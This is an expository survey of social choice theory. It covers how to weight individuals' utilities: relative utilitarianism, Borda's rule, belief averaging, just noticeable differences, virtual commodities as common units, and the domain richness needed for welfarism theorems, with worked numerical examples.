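If the menu contains only e, f and g, society is indifferent among them. Adding x, y and z cannot change this, because all three are comparable. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks the six alternatives by a weighted sum. The weighted sums for e, f and g are the weights of Ann, Ben and Cleo, so the three weights must be equal. We can now remove e, f and g, which are comparable to x, y and z. Since preferences over alternatives outside the menu do not matter, the weights would be equal even if no polar alternatives existed.

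This argument would fail if the axioms covered only redundant alternatives, because x is not redundant. Its utilities add up to 1.75, while those of every lottery over e, f and g add up to 1. Peitler and Schlag use a rule adapted from Sprumont to prove that the weaker axioms do not suffice. The rule adds 1 to everyone's rescaled utility, finds the lottery that maximises the product of the results, and weights each person by their factor in that product. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities (1, ½) in x, (0, 1) in y and (0, 0) in z. The product is highest in x, at 2 × 1.5, so Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1.5. Redundant alternatives do not affect the weights, because they leave the available utility lists unchanged, but merely comparable alternatives can.

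Comparability is therefore a strong assumption that comes close to assuming the conclusion. An alternative is comparable if it does not extend anybody's range, and the conclusion of the theorems is that only these ranges determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag look for the strongest axioms that avoid Arrow's impossibility, whereas Dhillon and Mertens look for the weakest that lead to relative utilitarianism. Someone who doubts that only the extremes should count will learn more from Dhillon and Mertens's theorem, even though its proof is much harder.

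### Choosing between the two scales

The menu-contingent rule can reverse the ranking of two alternatives when a third becomes unavailable. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cleo, y beats x by 1.83 to 1.75 when z is on the menu. Without z, x wins by 2 to 1 because two of the three people prefer it. If society had to choose between two alternatives at a time, the rule would produce Condorcet's cycle again. Under this rule, the sick child would also die if x and y were the only options. Pearce's example therefore supports the setting-contingent rule but counts against the menu-contingent one.

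Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for public policy, where governments decide on one measure after another and should do so consistently. They think the menu-contingent rule suits bargaining, because a fair compromise should not depend on proposals that somebody would never accept. In bargaining, the menu contains the outcomes that nobody considers worse than failing to reach an agreement.

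Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, characterises the resulting solution, which sets each person's utility to 0 for a breakdown and 1 for their best acceptable outcome, then maximises the sum. Nash's solution, which maximises the product, differs from it even when the scales are the same. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people, Nash's solution requires a coin toss and rules out giving the object to either person outright. But an arbitrator who obeys expected utility theory cannot strictly prefer a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, and so cannot rank the coin toss above both ways of giving the object outright.

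Relative utilitarianism can also follow from axioms for a single profile. Peitler and Schlag list derivations by Edi Karni (1998), Uzi Segal (2000), and Karni and Weymark (2024). Börgers and Choo explain that Karni's 1998 version builds on Harsanyi's idea of an observer who does not know which member of society they will be, while Segal keeps preferences fixed and varies the set of alternatives. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. It applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If strength is measured on the 0-to-1 scales, the axiom makes the weights equal almost immediately, but it also assumes that these are the right scales for comparing people.

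### Borda's rule as a sum of rank scores

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, objects to using attitudes to risk when the alternatives involve no risk, as in an election. He instead uses people's rankings to infer how strongly they prefer one alternative to another. His example has two groups of voters. Each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. The scores are per 100 voters.

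| Ranking of 45% | Ranking of 55% | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

When the first group moves z from the middle to the bottom, y overtakes x, even though nobody changes how they rank x against y. Maskin argues that this is reasonable. Suppose an observer has no advance information that distinguishes the alternatives, and someone's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0 in some order. The gap between x and y is then 10 if z lies between them, and 4 or 6 otherwise.

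His *modified independence* condition therefore requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same in any two profiles where each person ranks x and y in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them. The published theorem states that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition together with an unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Neutrality means that the rule treats all alternatives alike. Ranking consistency means that if several separate groups have the same social ranking, without ties, the alternative at the top must also come first when the groups vote together. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, none of whom is indifferent between any two alternatives.

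A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose voters can have only the three rankings of Condorcet's cycle: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a third of them have each ranking, society must be indifferent between x and y. If it strictly preferred x to y, neutrality and anonymity would require it to prefer y to z and z to x as well, so the social ranking would not be transitive. The same argument rules out a strict preference for y over x. In the first and last of the three rankings, x stands directly above y, so by modified independence, replacing one of these rankings with the other does not affect how society ranks x and y. Therefore x and y tie whenever two thirds of the voters prefer x. By positive responsiveness, x wins if more than two thirds prefer it, and y wins if fewer do. This is Borda's rule, since each voter who prefers x puts it one place above y, and each of the others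 puts y two places above x.

Under the rule, one person who ranks A two places above B cancels out two people who each rank B one place above A. Maskin notes that none of his axioms includes such comparisons between people, which follow only from the axioms together. Modified independence alone does not produce them. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies other rules that satisfy it, and Maskin cites one of Gendler's rules that meets every axiom except ranking consistency.

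Borda's rule is relative utilitarianism for people whose alternatives are evenly spaced in utility. If we subtract one point from every score and divide by the number of steps between first and last place, each person's scores run from 0 to 1. The even spacing makes the result sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the second profile in the table also includes x′, a slightly worse copy of x that everyone ranks directly below x. With four points for first place, x now beats y by 345 to 310, because x′ separates x from y in the first group's rankings. With actual von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, adding x′ would leave the sums for x and y unchanged, because x′ would be nobody's best or worst alternative.

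### When people hold different beliefs

When the probabilities are not given, people may disagree about how likely the outcomes are. Mongin showed in 1995 that society then cannot, in general, both obey expected utility theory and satisfy the Pareto condition. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, avoids this impossibility by weakening the Pareto condition. He characterises the rule that averages the probabilities assigned by everyone who is not completely indifferent, adds these people's utilities on the 0-to-1 scales, and ranks options by the expected value of this sum.

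In one of his examples, an uncertain option leads to outcome a in one state of the world and to b in the other. A safe option leads to c in both.

| | Probability of first state | a | b | c | Uncertain option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Society | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

The first person is indifferent and the second prefers the uncertain option, so strong Pareto would require society to choose it. But each of them values this option only because they expect their own favourite outcome, and they cannot both be right. Brandl's rule chooses the safe option. Another of Sprumont's rules, which adds the expected utilities that people calculate from their own beliefs, would choose the uncertain option by 1.8 to 1.7.

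Brandl's main axiom concerns someone who was completely indifferent and then forms preferences. If society was indifferent between two options, it must adopt this person's preference between them, provided the person's beliefs and society's earlier beliefs agree on the probability of every outcome under each option. A version of independence of redundant alternatives then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal. The remaining axioms require continuity, prevent anyone from imposing their beliefs on society, and make society indifferent when everyone is. The theorem does not cover profiles in which all utility functions are identical or exactly opposed.

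Averaging works less well when people have different information. Brandl describes two people who can bet on a race between three horses. One bet pays if horse 1 or 2 wins, the other if horse 3 wins. One person privately learns that horse 1 cannot run, and the other learns the same about horse 2. Each now thinks horse 3 has a one-half chance of winning. Averaging their beliefs gives the same probability, so the two bets look equally good. But together they know that neither horse 1 nor horse 2 can run, so horse 3 is certain to win. Brandl replies that the problem disappears if people can share their information and have a common interest in doing so. It remains if they cannot share it or have reasons to conceal it.

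### Equal ranges and equal stakes

Relative utilitarianism gives the difference between the best and the worst alternative the same value for everyone, although it may matter far more to one person than to another. Suppose Ann and Ben have comparable utilities that run from 0 to 10 for everyday outcomes. Ben assigns 5 to one further outcome, but Ann dreads it so much that she assigns it −90. Her everyday outcomes now take up only a tenth of her scale, so Ben's everyday interests count ten times as much as hers, even in decisions that have nothing to do with the outcome she dreads.

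An example from Peitler and Schlag shows how much this can matter for policy. A monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government banned charging the two groups different prices, the monopolist would charge everyone $30. The table shows consumer surplus, which is what the purchases are worth to consumers minus what they pay.

| | Students | Adults | Total |
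|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus with different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Surplus with one price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Rescaled utility with different prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Rescaled utility with one price | 0.06 | 0.33 | |

The ban increases the total surplus. But if there are as many students as adults, it lowers the sum of rescaled utilities, because the students lose more on their scale than the adults gain on theirs. Each scale runs from buying nothing to getting the product for free, a difference worth $40,000 to the students and $245,000 to the adults. A dollar of surplus therefore counts about six times as much if it goes to a student. Peitler and Schlag regard this extra weight as compensation for the adults not paying the students for their loss. Someone who thinks the adults have more at stake will see it as a distortion.

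When society decides in stages, rescaling also discards information about how much is at stake. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) gives an example with three people. The first likes x best and y least, with everything else halfway between. The second is indifferent between all outcomes, and the third has the opposite preferences to the first. Together they are indifferent. But if the first two form a district, the district adopts the first person's preferences and counts for two people, so x wins. Mori proves that with three or more outcomes, no rule that satisfies strong Pareto can always avoid such effects, so the problem is not specific to relative utilitarianism.

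Dhillon and Mertens respond to the worry that an extreme option changes the weights. Brandl reports that they consider the rule meaningful only if the set of alternatives is wide enough to contain everyone's best and worst outcomes, "limited only by feasibility and justice". If the set already contains these outcomes, nobody can manipulate the weights by adding another extreme option, and the weights stay the same from one decision to the next. On this view, Ann's dread is no longer exceptional, because the set will also contain something that Ben dreads.

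This is a good answer to the objection that the weights depend on an arbitrary list of options. But it requires a judgment about which outcomes justice allows before the rule can weigh anyone's interests, and it doesn't show that the distance between best and worst is equally important for everyone. Brandl treats this equal importance as a plausible postulate for a sufficiently wide set and attributes it partly to anonymity. Without anonymity, his theorem allows each person's scale to run from 0 to a different fixed number, which could reflect how much that person has at stake. Someone would then have to choose these numbers, which Brandl calls a "non-trivial ethical challenge".

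## Fixing the weights by a common unit of measurement

Relative utilitarianism takes its units from people's worst and best outcomes. Of two other proposals, one uses the smallest difference a person can notice, and the other uses a change in the alternatives that raises everyone's utility by the same amount.

### Just noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Psychologists measure a counterpart, the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person detects with a fixed probability, usually 75%.

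Duncan Luce brought this idea into the theory of choice in 1956. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1, for every n. If indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between no sugar and any amount of it. Luce therefore gave each person a utility function u and a threshold δ, and assumed that the person prefers x to y exactly when

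u(x) − u(y) > δ.

The threshold gives meaning to differences in utility. Suppose it is 1, and Ann's utilities for x, y and z are 6, 1.5 and 0. Then x and y are more than four thresholds apart, and y and z are less than two apart. If there are enough alternatives in between, this holds for every function that represents her preferences with the same threshold. We can stretch the scale within a single threshold without changing the number of whole thresholds between two alternatives.

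Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use the thresholds to compare people. An alternative gives each person i a bundle of private goods xᵢ, which i judges in Luce's way, with utility uᵢ and threshold δᵢ. Society has its own utility function u₀ and threshold δ₀. The only axiom, *Consistency*, requires that when two alternatives differ only in one person's bundle, society prefers one to the other if and only if that person does. So when only Ann's bundle changes, society has a preference exactly when the change is large enough for Ann to notice.

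Their theorem assumes that all the utility functions are continuous and that individual utilities have no upper or lower limit. Consistency then holds if and only if social utility is a continuous, increasing function of individual utilities and satisfies

u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)uᵢ(xᵢ)

on every *grid*, a set of alternatives between which each person's utility differs by a whole number of thresholds. A person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to their threshold.

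The main step of the proof is to show that raising Ann's utility by one threshold, δ_Ann, raises social utility, u₀, by exactly δ₀. Ann doesn't notice a rise of δ_Ann, so society doesn't either, and u₀ rises by at most δ₀. She does notice a slightly larger rise, so u₀ then rises by more than δ₀. By continuity, a rise of δ_Ann must add exactly δ₀. The same is true of everyone else's threshold, whatever utility levels people start from, so we can move across the grid one threshold at a time and add up the steps.

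Unlike the theorems based on unit comparability, this one needs only a single utility profile, and it assumes neither Arrow's independence condition nor anonymity. The result depends mainly on the requirement that society ignore changes that individuals don't notice. Without it, any larger weights would be possible, and social utility would not have to be a sum. But this requirement also prevents social indifference from being transitive. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that we can restore transitivity by directly assuming that society is indifferent to which of two people gains one threshold, which makes the equal treatment of thresholds explicit.

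Between the points of a grid, the formula may fail. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a threshold of 1 and utilities a and b. Society could use the function

a + b + 0.1 sin(2πa) sin(2πb),

which satisfies Consistency but gives 0.6 for utilities of (¼, ¼) and 0.5 for (½, 0). Such errors always stay below one social threshold per person. In a large society, however, they could matter for a policy that affects millions of people by less than a threshold each.

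The proposed remedy is to apply Consistency at every detection probability between 50% and 100%, since the thresholds shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 50%. This requires further axioms to connect the different probabilities, and it works only if the ratio between two people's thresholds is the same at every probability. If Ann's threshold is half of Ben's at 75% but equal to his at 60%, her weight relative to his depends on which probability laboratories use by convention.

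### Finer discrimination and larger weights

According to Weber's law, a rough generalisation from 1834, people notice a change in a stimulus when it exceeds a certain percentage. Suppose this also holds for income, and that utility is the logarithm of income. Ann notices increases of more than 5%, while Ben notices only those of more than 10.25%, which is the result of two successive increases of 5%. His threshold is then twice hers:

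log 1.1025 = 2 log 1.05.

Ann's weight is therefore twice Ben's. If they share an income of 300, and we also apply the formula between grid points, society maximises 2 log a + log b by giving Ann a = 200 and Ben b = 100. They would get 150 each if they were equally perceptive.

The method gives more appealing results when people differ in their circumstances. If everyone notices a 5% change, an extra $100 is worth about two thresholds to someone with $1,000 but only a fiftieth of a threshold to someone with $100,000, which supports progressive taxation. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, also imagine two professors who both want the only parking space next to their building. One uses a wheelchair and is likely to notice any extra distance, whereas the other may not, so the wheelchair user should get the space.

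The paper considers a case in which one of two people is a wine connoisseur, who detects many differences between a fine wine and an ordinary one. The rule gives her the fine wine, which seems unfair, particularly if she acquired her taste by being rich. The paper's explanation is that we expect the other person to be able to learn, and it adds a second period in which past consumption makes people more sensitive.

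Suppose there is one fine bottle in each period, and consider only the utility it provides. Ann gets 10 log 2 thresholds from each bottle she drinks. Ben gets nothing from his first bottle, but 40(1 − e⁻¹) log 2 thresholds from his second. Giving both bottles to Ann yields a total of 13.9 thresholds, and giving both to Ben yields 17.5, so Ben gets both. If his capacity to learn were half as large, his total would fall to 8.8 and Ann would get both. The extended model thus favours whoever will eventually notice most, which helps a talented beginner but not someone whose palate will never improve.

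A person may also care about a difference she fails to notice. Someone who wants as little sugar as possible may be unable to taste a small difference, but she would act on it if she had a kitchen scale. Argenziano and Gilboa take no position on which relation is true indifference, and rely on preferences formed without instruments. This restriction is important because the weights would otherwise depend on equipment. If an instrument let Ann detect changes of 1% instead of 5%, her weight would increase almost fivefold, though her interests would not have changed.

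Yew-Kwang Ng had already derived Edgeworth's rule in 1975, from a different axiom. Roughly, if at least half of the population prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, society must prefer x. Argenziano and Gilboa object that society would then have to approve of taking a cent from Ben without his noticing, as long as Ann notices the gain. In a reply published in 2024, Ng argues that such transfers also count as improvements under their rule. He is right if the gain is large enough. For example, when Ann gains three thresholds and Ben loses less than one, social utility rises by more than two. But if we extend the sum to all utility levels, unnoticed losses still count, so when a thousand people each lose a hundredth of a threshold, the total loss is ten thresholds.

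Ng's more serious point is that Consistency is hard to justify when one person's consumption affects others. If Ann gets a car, her neighbours may envy her or breathe its fumes, even though their own bundles stay the same. Society then has no reason simply to adopt Ann's preference. Ng would hold other people's utilities constant instead of their bundles. The proof still works, but the result no longer rests on consumer choices alone, and Argenziano and Gilboa regard that reliance on consumer choices as the main attraction of their approach. Even for private goods, Ng adds, market data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so measuring them may require experiments.

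### A unit made of transfers

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from people's preferences and need no data on perception. In their simplest case, a dollar serves as the unit. Suppose an alternative consists of a payment m that everyone receives and a public park of size k. A person's utility is *quasilinear* if it has the form

m + v(k),

where the function v may differ from person to person. Raising the payment by t dollars then raises everybody's utility by t, whatever the size of the park. A utility difference of 5 means the same for everyone, namely the value of five more dollars.

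A *virtual commodity* generalises the dollar. It is a family of transformations φₜ, where φₜ(x) stands for the alternative x with t units of the commodity added. Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding t units and then s units is the same as adding s + t at once:

φ₀(x) = x and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

A profile of utilities is *interpersonally comparable* if there is one virtual commodity for which

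uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every alternative x and every feasible amount t. The commodity need not be a physical good. For example, if φₜ multiplies everyone's income by eᵗ, it adds t to the logarithm of each income, so logarithmic utilities are comparable.

A virtual commodity can measure a person's preferences if more of it is always better and if adding the same amount to two alternatives never changes how the person ranks them. It then determines the person's utility function up to a constant. The definition requires only that a planner could consistently treat people's utilities as measurements in one unit. People whose utilities rise by the same amount need not feel the same increase in happiness.

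Caradonna and Raines then ask how to aggregate comparable utilities. Their Theorem 2 concerns functionals defined on all comparable profiles of smooth utilities on an open, convex set of alternatives with at least two dimensions. Such a functional satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and unit comparability if and only if it is equal-weight utilitarianism.

These are the axioms d'Aspremont and Gevers used in 1977, and the proof is essentially theirs. We still have to show that the smaller domain contains the profiles used in the proof. In the park example, suppose three alternatives have parks of different sizes and payments of 1, 2 and 3, and we want Ann's utilities for them to be 6, 5 and 0. We choose a smooth function v with values of 5, 3 and −3 at the three park sizes. We can do the same for everyone else, so any three utility lists can occur. If two of the parks are the same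 size, we use a different virtual commodity as the unit.

Unit comparability is still an axiom here, but it now has a justification. The only transformations of individual utilities that keep every comparable profile comparable are a common rescaling and a separate shift for each person. A planner who relies only on utility differences measured in the common unit should not react to these transformations. Anonymity remains an ethical assumption. In the quasilinear case, it makes a benefit worth one dollar to a person count the same whether that person is rich or poor.

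### The gradient test

Caradonna and Raines check whether a profile is comparable using the gradient of each person's utility, which lists how fast that utility rises along each dimension of the alternatives. Under a mild regularity condition, the profile is comparable if and only if, at every alternative, no linear combination of the gradients with coefficients that sum to 1 equals the zero vector. The coefficients may be negative.

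- Gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass. Multiplying them by c and 1 − c gives (c, 1 − c), which is never (0, 0). Adding one unit along both dimensions raises both people's utilities by 1.
- Gradients of (1, 0) and (2, 0) fail, because 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (2, 0) = (0, 0). Any change that raises the first person's utility by 1 raises the second person's by 2, so no change can raise both by 1.

In the second case, both people have the same preferences, and halving the second person's numbers would make the profile comparable. Sometimes no choice of numbers makes a profile comparable. If Ann, Ben and Cleo divide a fixed income and each cares only about their own share, we can describe every division by Ann's and Ben's shares. With utilities equal to the shares, the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and their average is zero. Measuring utility differently would not help, because a unit must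 be something that everybody wants more of, and no redivision benefits everybody. The theory therefore cannot handle purely distributive conflicts unless the set of alternatives also includes ways of making everyone better off.

Passing the test doesn't settle the weights either. Let the two dimensions be the amounts that Ann and Ben receive, without a fixed total. If Ben's utility is twice his amount, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the profile still passes. The common unit is now one more for Ann together with half as much more for Ben. Theorem 2 requires society to add the utilities in both cases:

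| Alternative | Ann receives | Ben receives | Sum with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) | Sum with gradients (1, 0), (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Ann and Ben have the same preferences in both cases, but the social ranking reverses. If no one's gradient is a combination of the others', every choice of utility functions for the same preferences passes the test, so choosing a unit amounts to choosing the weights.

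With more people, preferences restrict the choice of unit. Suppose Cleo cares about the total that Ann and Ben receive. For the common unit to raise her utility by 1, her utility must be half the total in the first case and two thirds of it in the second. Her scale now depends on Ann's and Ben's, but either unit is still possible. Adding her utility gives 7.5 for x and 6 for y in the first case, and about 9.3 for x and 9.7 for y in the second, so the social ranking still reverses. More generally, Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently diverse society, a limited number of parameters describes all the possible units near a given alternative.

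### Units for expected utility

For preferences over lotteries, several familiar rules are sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Suppose everyone will receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities of the three prizes are 0, 0.8 and 1 for Ann, and 0, 0.2 and 1 for Ben. Option p gives $50 for certain, and option q gives a 45% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Ann's and Ben's expected utilities are (0.8, 0.2) for p and (0.45, 0.45) for q.

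| Common unit | Resulting rule | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting probability from $0 to $100 | Relative utilitarianism | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shifting probability from $0 to $50 | Harsanyi's sum with weights 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| Shifting probability from $50 to $100 | Harsanyi's sum with weights 1/0.2 and 1/0.8 | 4.25 | 2.81 |
| Raising the probabilities of $50 and $100 by the same percentage | Nash product | 0.16 | 0.20 |
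| A combination of the first and fourth units | Product after adding 1 to each utility | 2.16 | 2.10 |

(The theory strictly covers only lotteries that give every prize a positive probability, but small adjustments to p and q would not change these rankings.)

In the first three rows, a person's weight is 1 divided by their gain from the shift in probability. For example, a shift from $0 to $50 benefits Ann four times as much as Ben, so her weight must be a quarter of his to make their weighted gains equal. In the fourth row, the unit multiplies both people's expected utilities by the same factor, so the comparable utilities are the logarithms of the expected utilities, and adding these gives the same ranking as Nash's product. The last row works the same way, with 1 added to each utility first.

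Caradonna and Raines show that if expected-utility preferences are sufficiently diverse, the only possible common units are shifts of probability, proportional changes and combinations of the two. They present this as a new answer to Weymark's objection that using von Neumann-Morgenstern functions is arbitrary. The result excludes most alternatives, such as squaring everyone's expected utility. But it permits taking logarithms, which gives extra weight to people whose expected utility is low, so it does not settle the dispute over how much priority they should have.

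The choice of unit can also change which policy is recommended. In one example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and two taxes on different goods raise the same revenue. One common method measures each household's utility by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. By this method, the first tax causes a total loss of 1.55 and the second a loss of 1.31. The three utility functions fail the gradient test, and Caradonna and Raines call the sum of these functions incoherent. They prefer a unit defined by raising all of a household's consumption by the same percentage. In that unit, the first tax causes a loss of 0.65 and the second a loss of 0.88, so the first tax is now the better choice.

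This reversal comes more from distribution than from incoherence. The percentage unit makes a dollar count half as much for a household with twice the income, and the richest household spends most on the first good. If we keep the original method but divide each household's loss by its income, the losses become 0.97 and 1.11, and the first tax is again better. The gradient test excludes the original method, but a planner still needs an ethical reason to treat equal percentage changes as equally important for rich and poor.

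### Thresholds as a virtual commodity

The just noticeable difference is a possible common unit in this theory, at least in the earlier example with logarithmic utilities. Raising Ann's income by 5% and Ben's by 10.25% increases the utility of each by one threshold, and we can repeat the change as often as we like. Raising both incomes by 5% is another common unit. If Ann and Ben again have 300 to share, the weights fixed by the first unit give her 200 and him 100, and those fixed by the second give them 150 each. Preferences over income are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which unit to use.

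Data about perception do distinguish the two units. Once we agree on a detection probability, how finely people discriminate is a matter of fact, and under Consistency these facts determine the weights completely. The ethical choice is whether to accept that one threshold matters equally for everyone. Equal importance is hard to defend if Ann merely has sharper senses than Ben. Caradonna and Raines assume less about what matters to people, and they rule out utility scales that no common unit could produce. The planner must still choose among the remaining units, and that choice determines how large a gain to Ann makes up for a given loss to Ben.

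## How rich the alternatives and profiles must be

The proof of neutrality and the theorems built on it use auxiliary profiles, so the domain must contain those profiles. Caradonna and Raines had to check this for comparable utilities. A domain may lack the profiles because there is no third alternative, or because utilities cannot vary freely, however many alternatives there are. In both cases independence and Pareto indifference exclude fewer rules, and some rules that are not weighted sums can satisfy all the axioms.

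### Two alternatives

If x and y are the only alternatives, majority rule satisfies every axiom in the 1977 theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers. Society ranks x at least as high as y if at least as many people prefer x as prefer y. Independence holds trivially because x and y are the only pair. Strong Pareto holds because, if nobody is worse off in x and somebody is better off, everyone who is not indifferent prefers x. Anonymity holds because only the numbers of people matter. Unit comparability holds because rescalings and shifts do not change anybody's preference. The social ranking is transitive because a cycle needs three alternatives.

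Majority rule is nevertheless not a weighted sum. Consider three profiles, described by how much each person gains from a move from y to x:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | 1 | 1 | −10 | x |
| Second profile | 1 | −10 | 1 | x |
| Third profile | −10 | 1 | 1 | x |

For any weights, the three weighted sums of these gains add up to −8(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is negative. At least one of the three sums is therefore negative, and in that profile y has the higher weighted sum. So majority rule is not even weakly weighted utilitarian.

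Majority rule is neutral, unlike the earlier rule that favoured the status quo, because it depends only on the two alternatives' utility lists. It fails at the next step of the welfarism theorem because its comparisons of lists are not transitive. In the table from the first section, (6, 0, 3) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (0, 3, 4), which beats (6, 0, 3). With only two alternatives, no profile contains all three lists, so this cycle never appears in a social ranking.

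The hyperplane proof fails for the same reason. It needs the set of acceptable changes to be convex, which it derives from transitivity. Majority rule accepts the changes (1, 1, −4) and (1, −4, 1) but rejects their average, (1, −1.5, −1.5).

Majority rule also satisfies non-comparability and has no dictator, so Sen's impossibility theorem requires at least three alternatives too. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that majority rule coincides with Borda's method when there are only two alternatives.

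### Lotteries over two outcomes

Allowing lotteries between x and y creates infinitely many alternatives, but it does not help. Let p be the probability of x. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility then has the form

Uᵢ(p) = Uᵢ(y) + dᵢp, where dᵢ = Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y).

The lotteries form a line segment, and each person's utility is a straight line along it with slope dᵢ. Suppose society counts the positive slopes, subtracts the number of negative ones, and uses the result m as its own slope. Its utility for the lottery is then mp. We can check this rule against the axioms of Mongin's multi-profile version of Harsanyi's theorem:

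- Society obeys expected utility theory, because mp is linear in p.
- Independence holds because two points determine a straight line. If two profiles agree on two different lotteries, they agree on all of them, so they are the same profile.
- Pareto indifference holds because everyone can be indifferent between two different lotteries only if every slope is zero. Then m is zero too.
- Strong Pareto holds because, if a higher p benefits somebody and harms nobody, no slope is negative and at least one is positive. So m is positive.

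The rule is also anonymous. But if we read the gains in the table above as slopes, m is 1 in all three profiles, and we already know that no constant weights favour x in all three.

Harsanyi's single-profile theorem still holds on the line segment, so each profile has weights that fit it. For instance, weights of 6, 1 and 6 fit the second profile, since 6 − 10 + 6 = 2, but not the first, where 6 + 1 − 60 = −53. The multi-profile version fails because no one set of weights fits every profile.

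Mongin therefore assumes that the set of alternatives has at least two dimensions. Lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, and two different profiles can agree on how to rank two corners while differing on the third. Independence then requires society to rank those two corners the same way in both profiles. Majority rule no longer satisfies the axioms, because it can produce a Condorcet cycle among the three corners.

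The second dimension also lets Mongin complete the neutrality proof when the lotteries involved lie on one line. Suppose r is an even chance of p or q. The usual proof uses a profile that gives r the same utilities as p and leaves the utilities of q unchanged. But r's utilities must lie halfway between those of p and q, so no such profile exists unless p and q already have equal utilities. Mongin instead uses the second dimension to pick a lottery w off the line, replaces p with w, and then replaces w with r.

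Mongin calls the assumption "benign", which is fair for lotteries, since very few social decisions have only two possible outcomes. His theorem also covers convex sets of riskless alternatives, provided that utilities are linear along every line. For example, if people's utilities depend linearly on how a fixed budget is divided among projects, the theorem applies when there are at least three projects, but not when there are two.

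### Counting alternatives for relative utilitarianism

Three alternatives are enough for the theorems on weighted sums, whatever the size of the population. Peitler and Schlag's two theorems on relative utilitarianism need more alternatives as the population grows. For n people, they hold if there are at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives and fail if there are fewer than 2n + 1.

The failure arises because the relaxed axioms apply only to comparable alternatives, and an alternative is not comparable if it is anyone's sole favourite or sole least favourite. Each person has at most one of each, so n people can exclude at most 2n alternatives. If there are no more than 2n alternatives, some profiles contain no comparable ones, and the relaxed axioms place no constraints on those profiles.

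Here is such a profile for two people and four alternatives:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum with Ann counted twice | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |

Ann alone makes a and b incomparable to the rest, and Ben does the same for c and d. Suppose society generally follows relative utilitarianism but, in profiles like this one, doubles the weight of anyone who is indifferent between their two middle alternatives. It then ranks a above c, while relative utilitarianism ranks c above a.

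This rule obeys expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity. Society satisfies the axioms of the menu-contingent theorem by doubling the weight only when all four alternatives are on the menu. Any alternative removed from that menu is incomparable, so the axiom allows the ranking of the rest to change. Society satisfies the axioms of the setting-contingent theorem by doubling the weight on every menu. The axiom about preferences outside the menu never applies, because nothing outside the menu is comparable.

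With 2n + 1 alternatives, every profile contains at least one comparable alternative, so this construction is impossible, but this does not prove that the theorems hold. For three people, six alternatives are too few and ten are enough, but the paper leaves seven, eight and nine open.

The bound applies to all possible alternatives, not just those available to choose from. If the alternatives are income distributions or tax schedules, there are more than enough even for a large country. The bound is restrictive if the alternatives are candidates in an election. With a million voters, there would have to be more than two million candidates, unless we also count candidates who are merely conceivable.

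### Incomes and selfish preferences

Economists usually assume that people care only about their own consumption and prefer more to less. These assumptions exclude most profiles, so it is not obvious that the welfarism theorem still holds.

It fails if there is only one good. Suppose the alternatives are all distributions of income, without a fixed total, and a person's utility may be any increasing function of their own income. Then any three lists of utilities can occur together, because we can choose three incomes for each person in the required order and then choose a function with the required values. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that if we insist on measuring utility by consumption itself, only one profile remains.

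The domain thus satisfies the richness condition from their survey. But that condition only lets us derive an ordering of utility lists from neutrality. It does not ensure that independence and Pareto indifference imply neutrality, a step that they prove for the domain of all profiles. With one good, two distributions give everyone the same utility only if they are identical, so Pareto indifference never applies to two different distributions.

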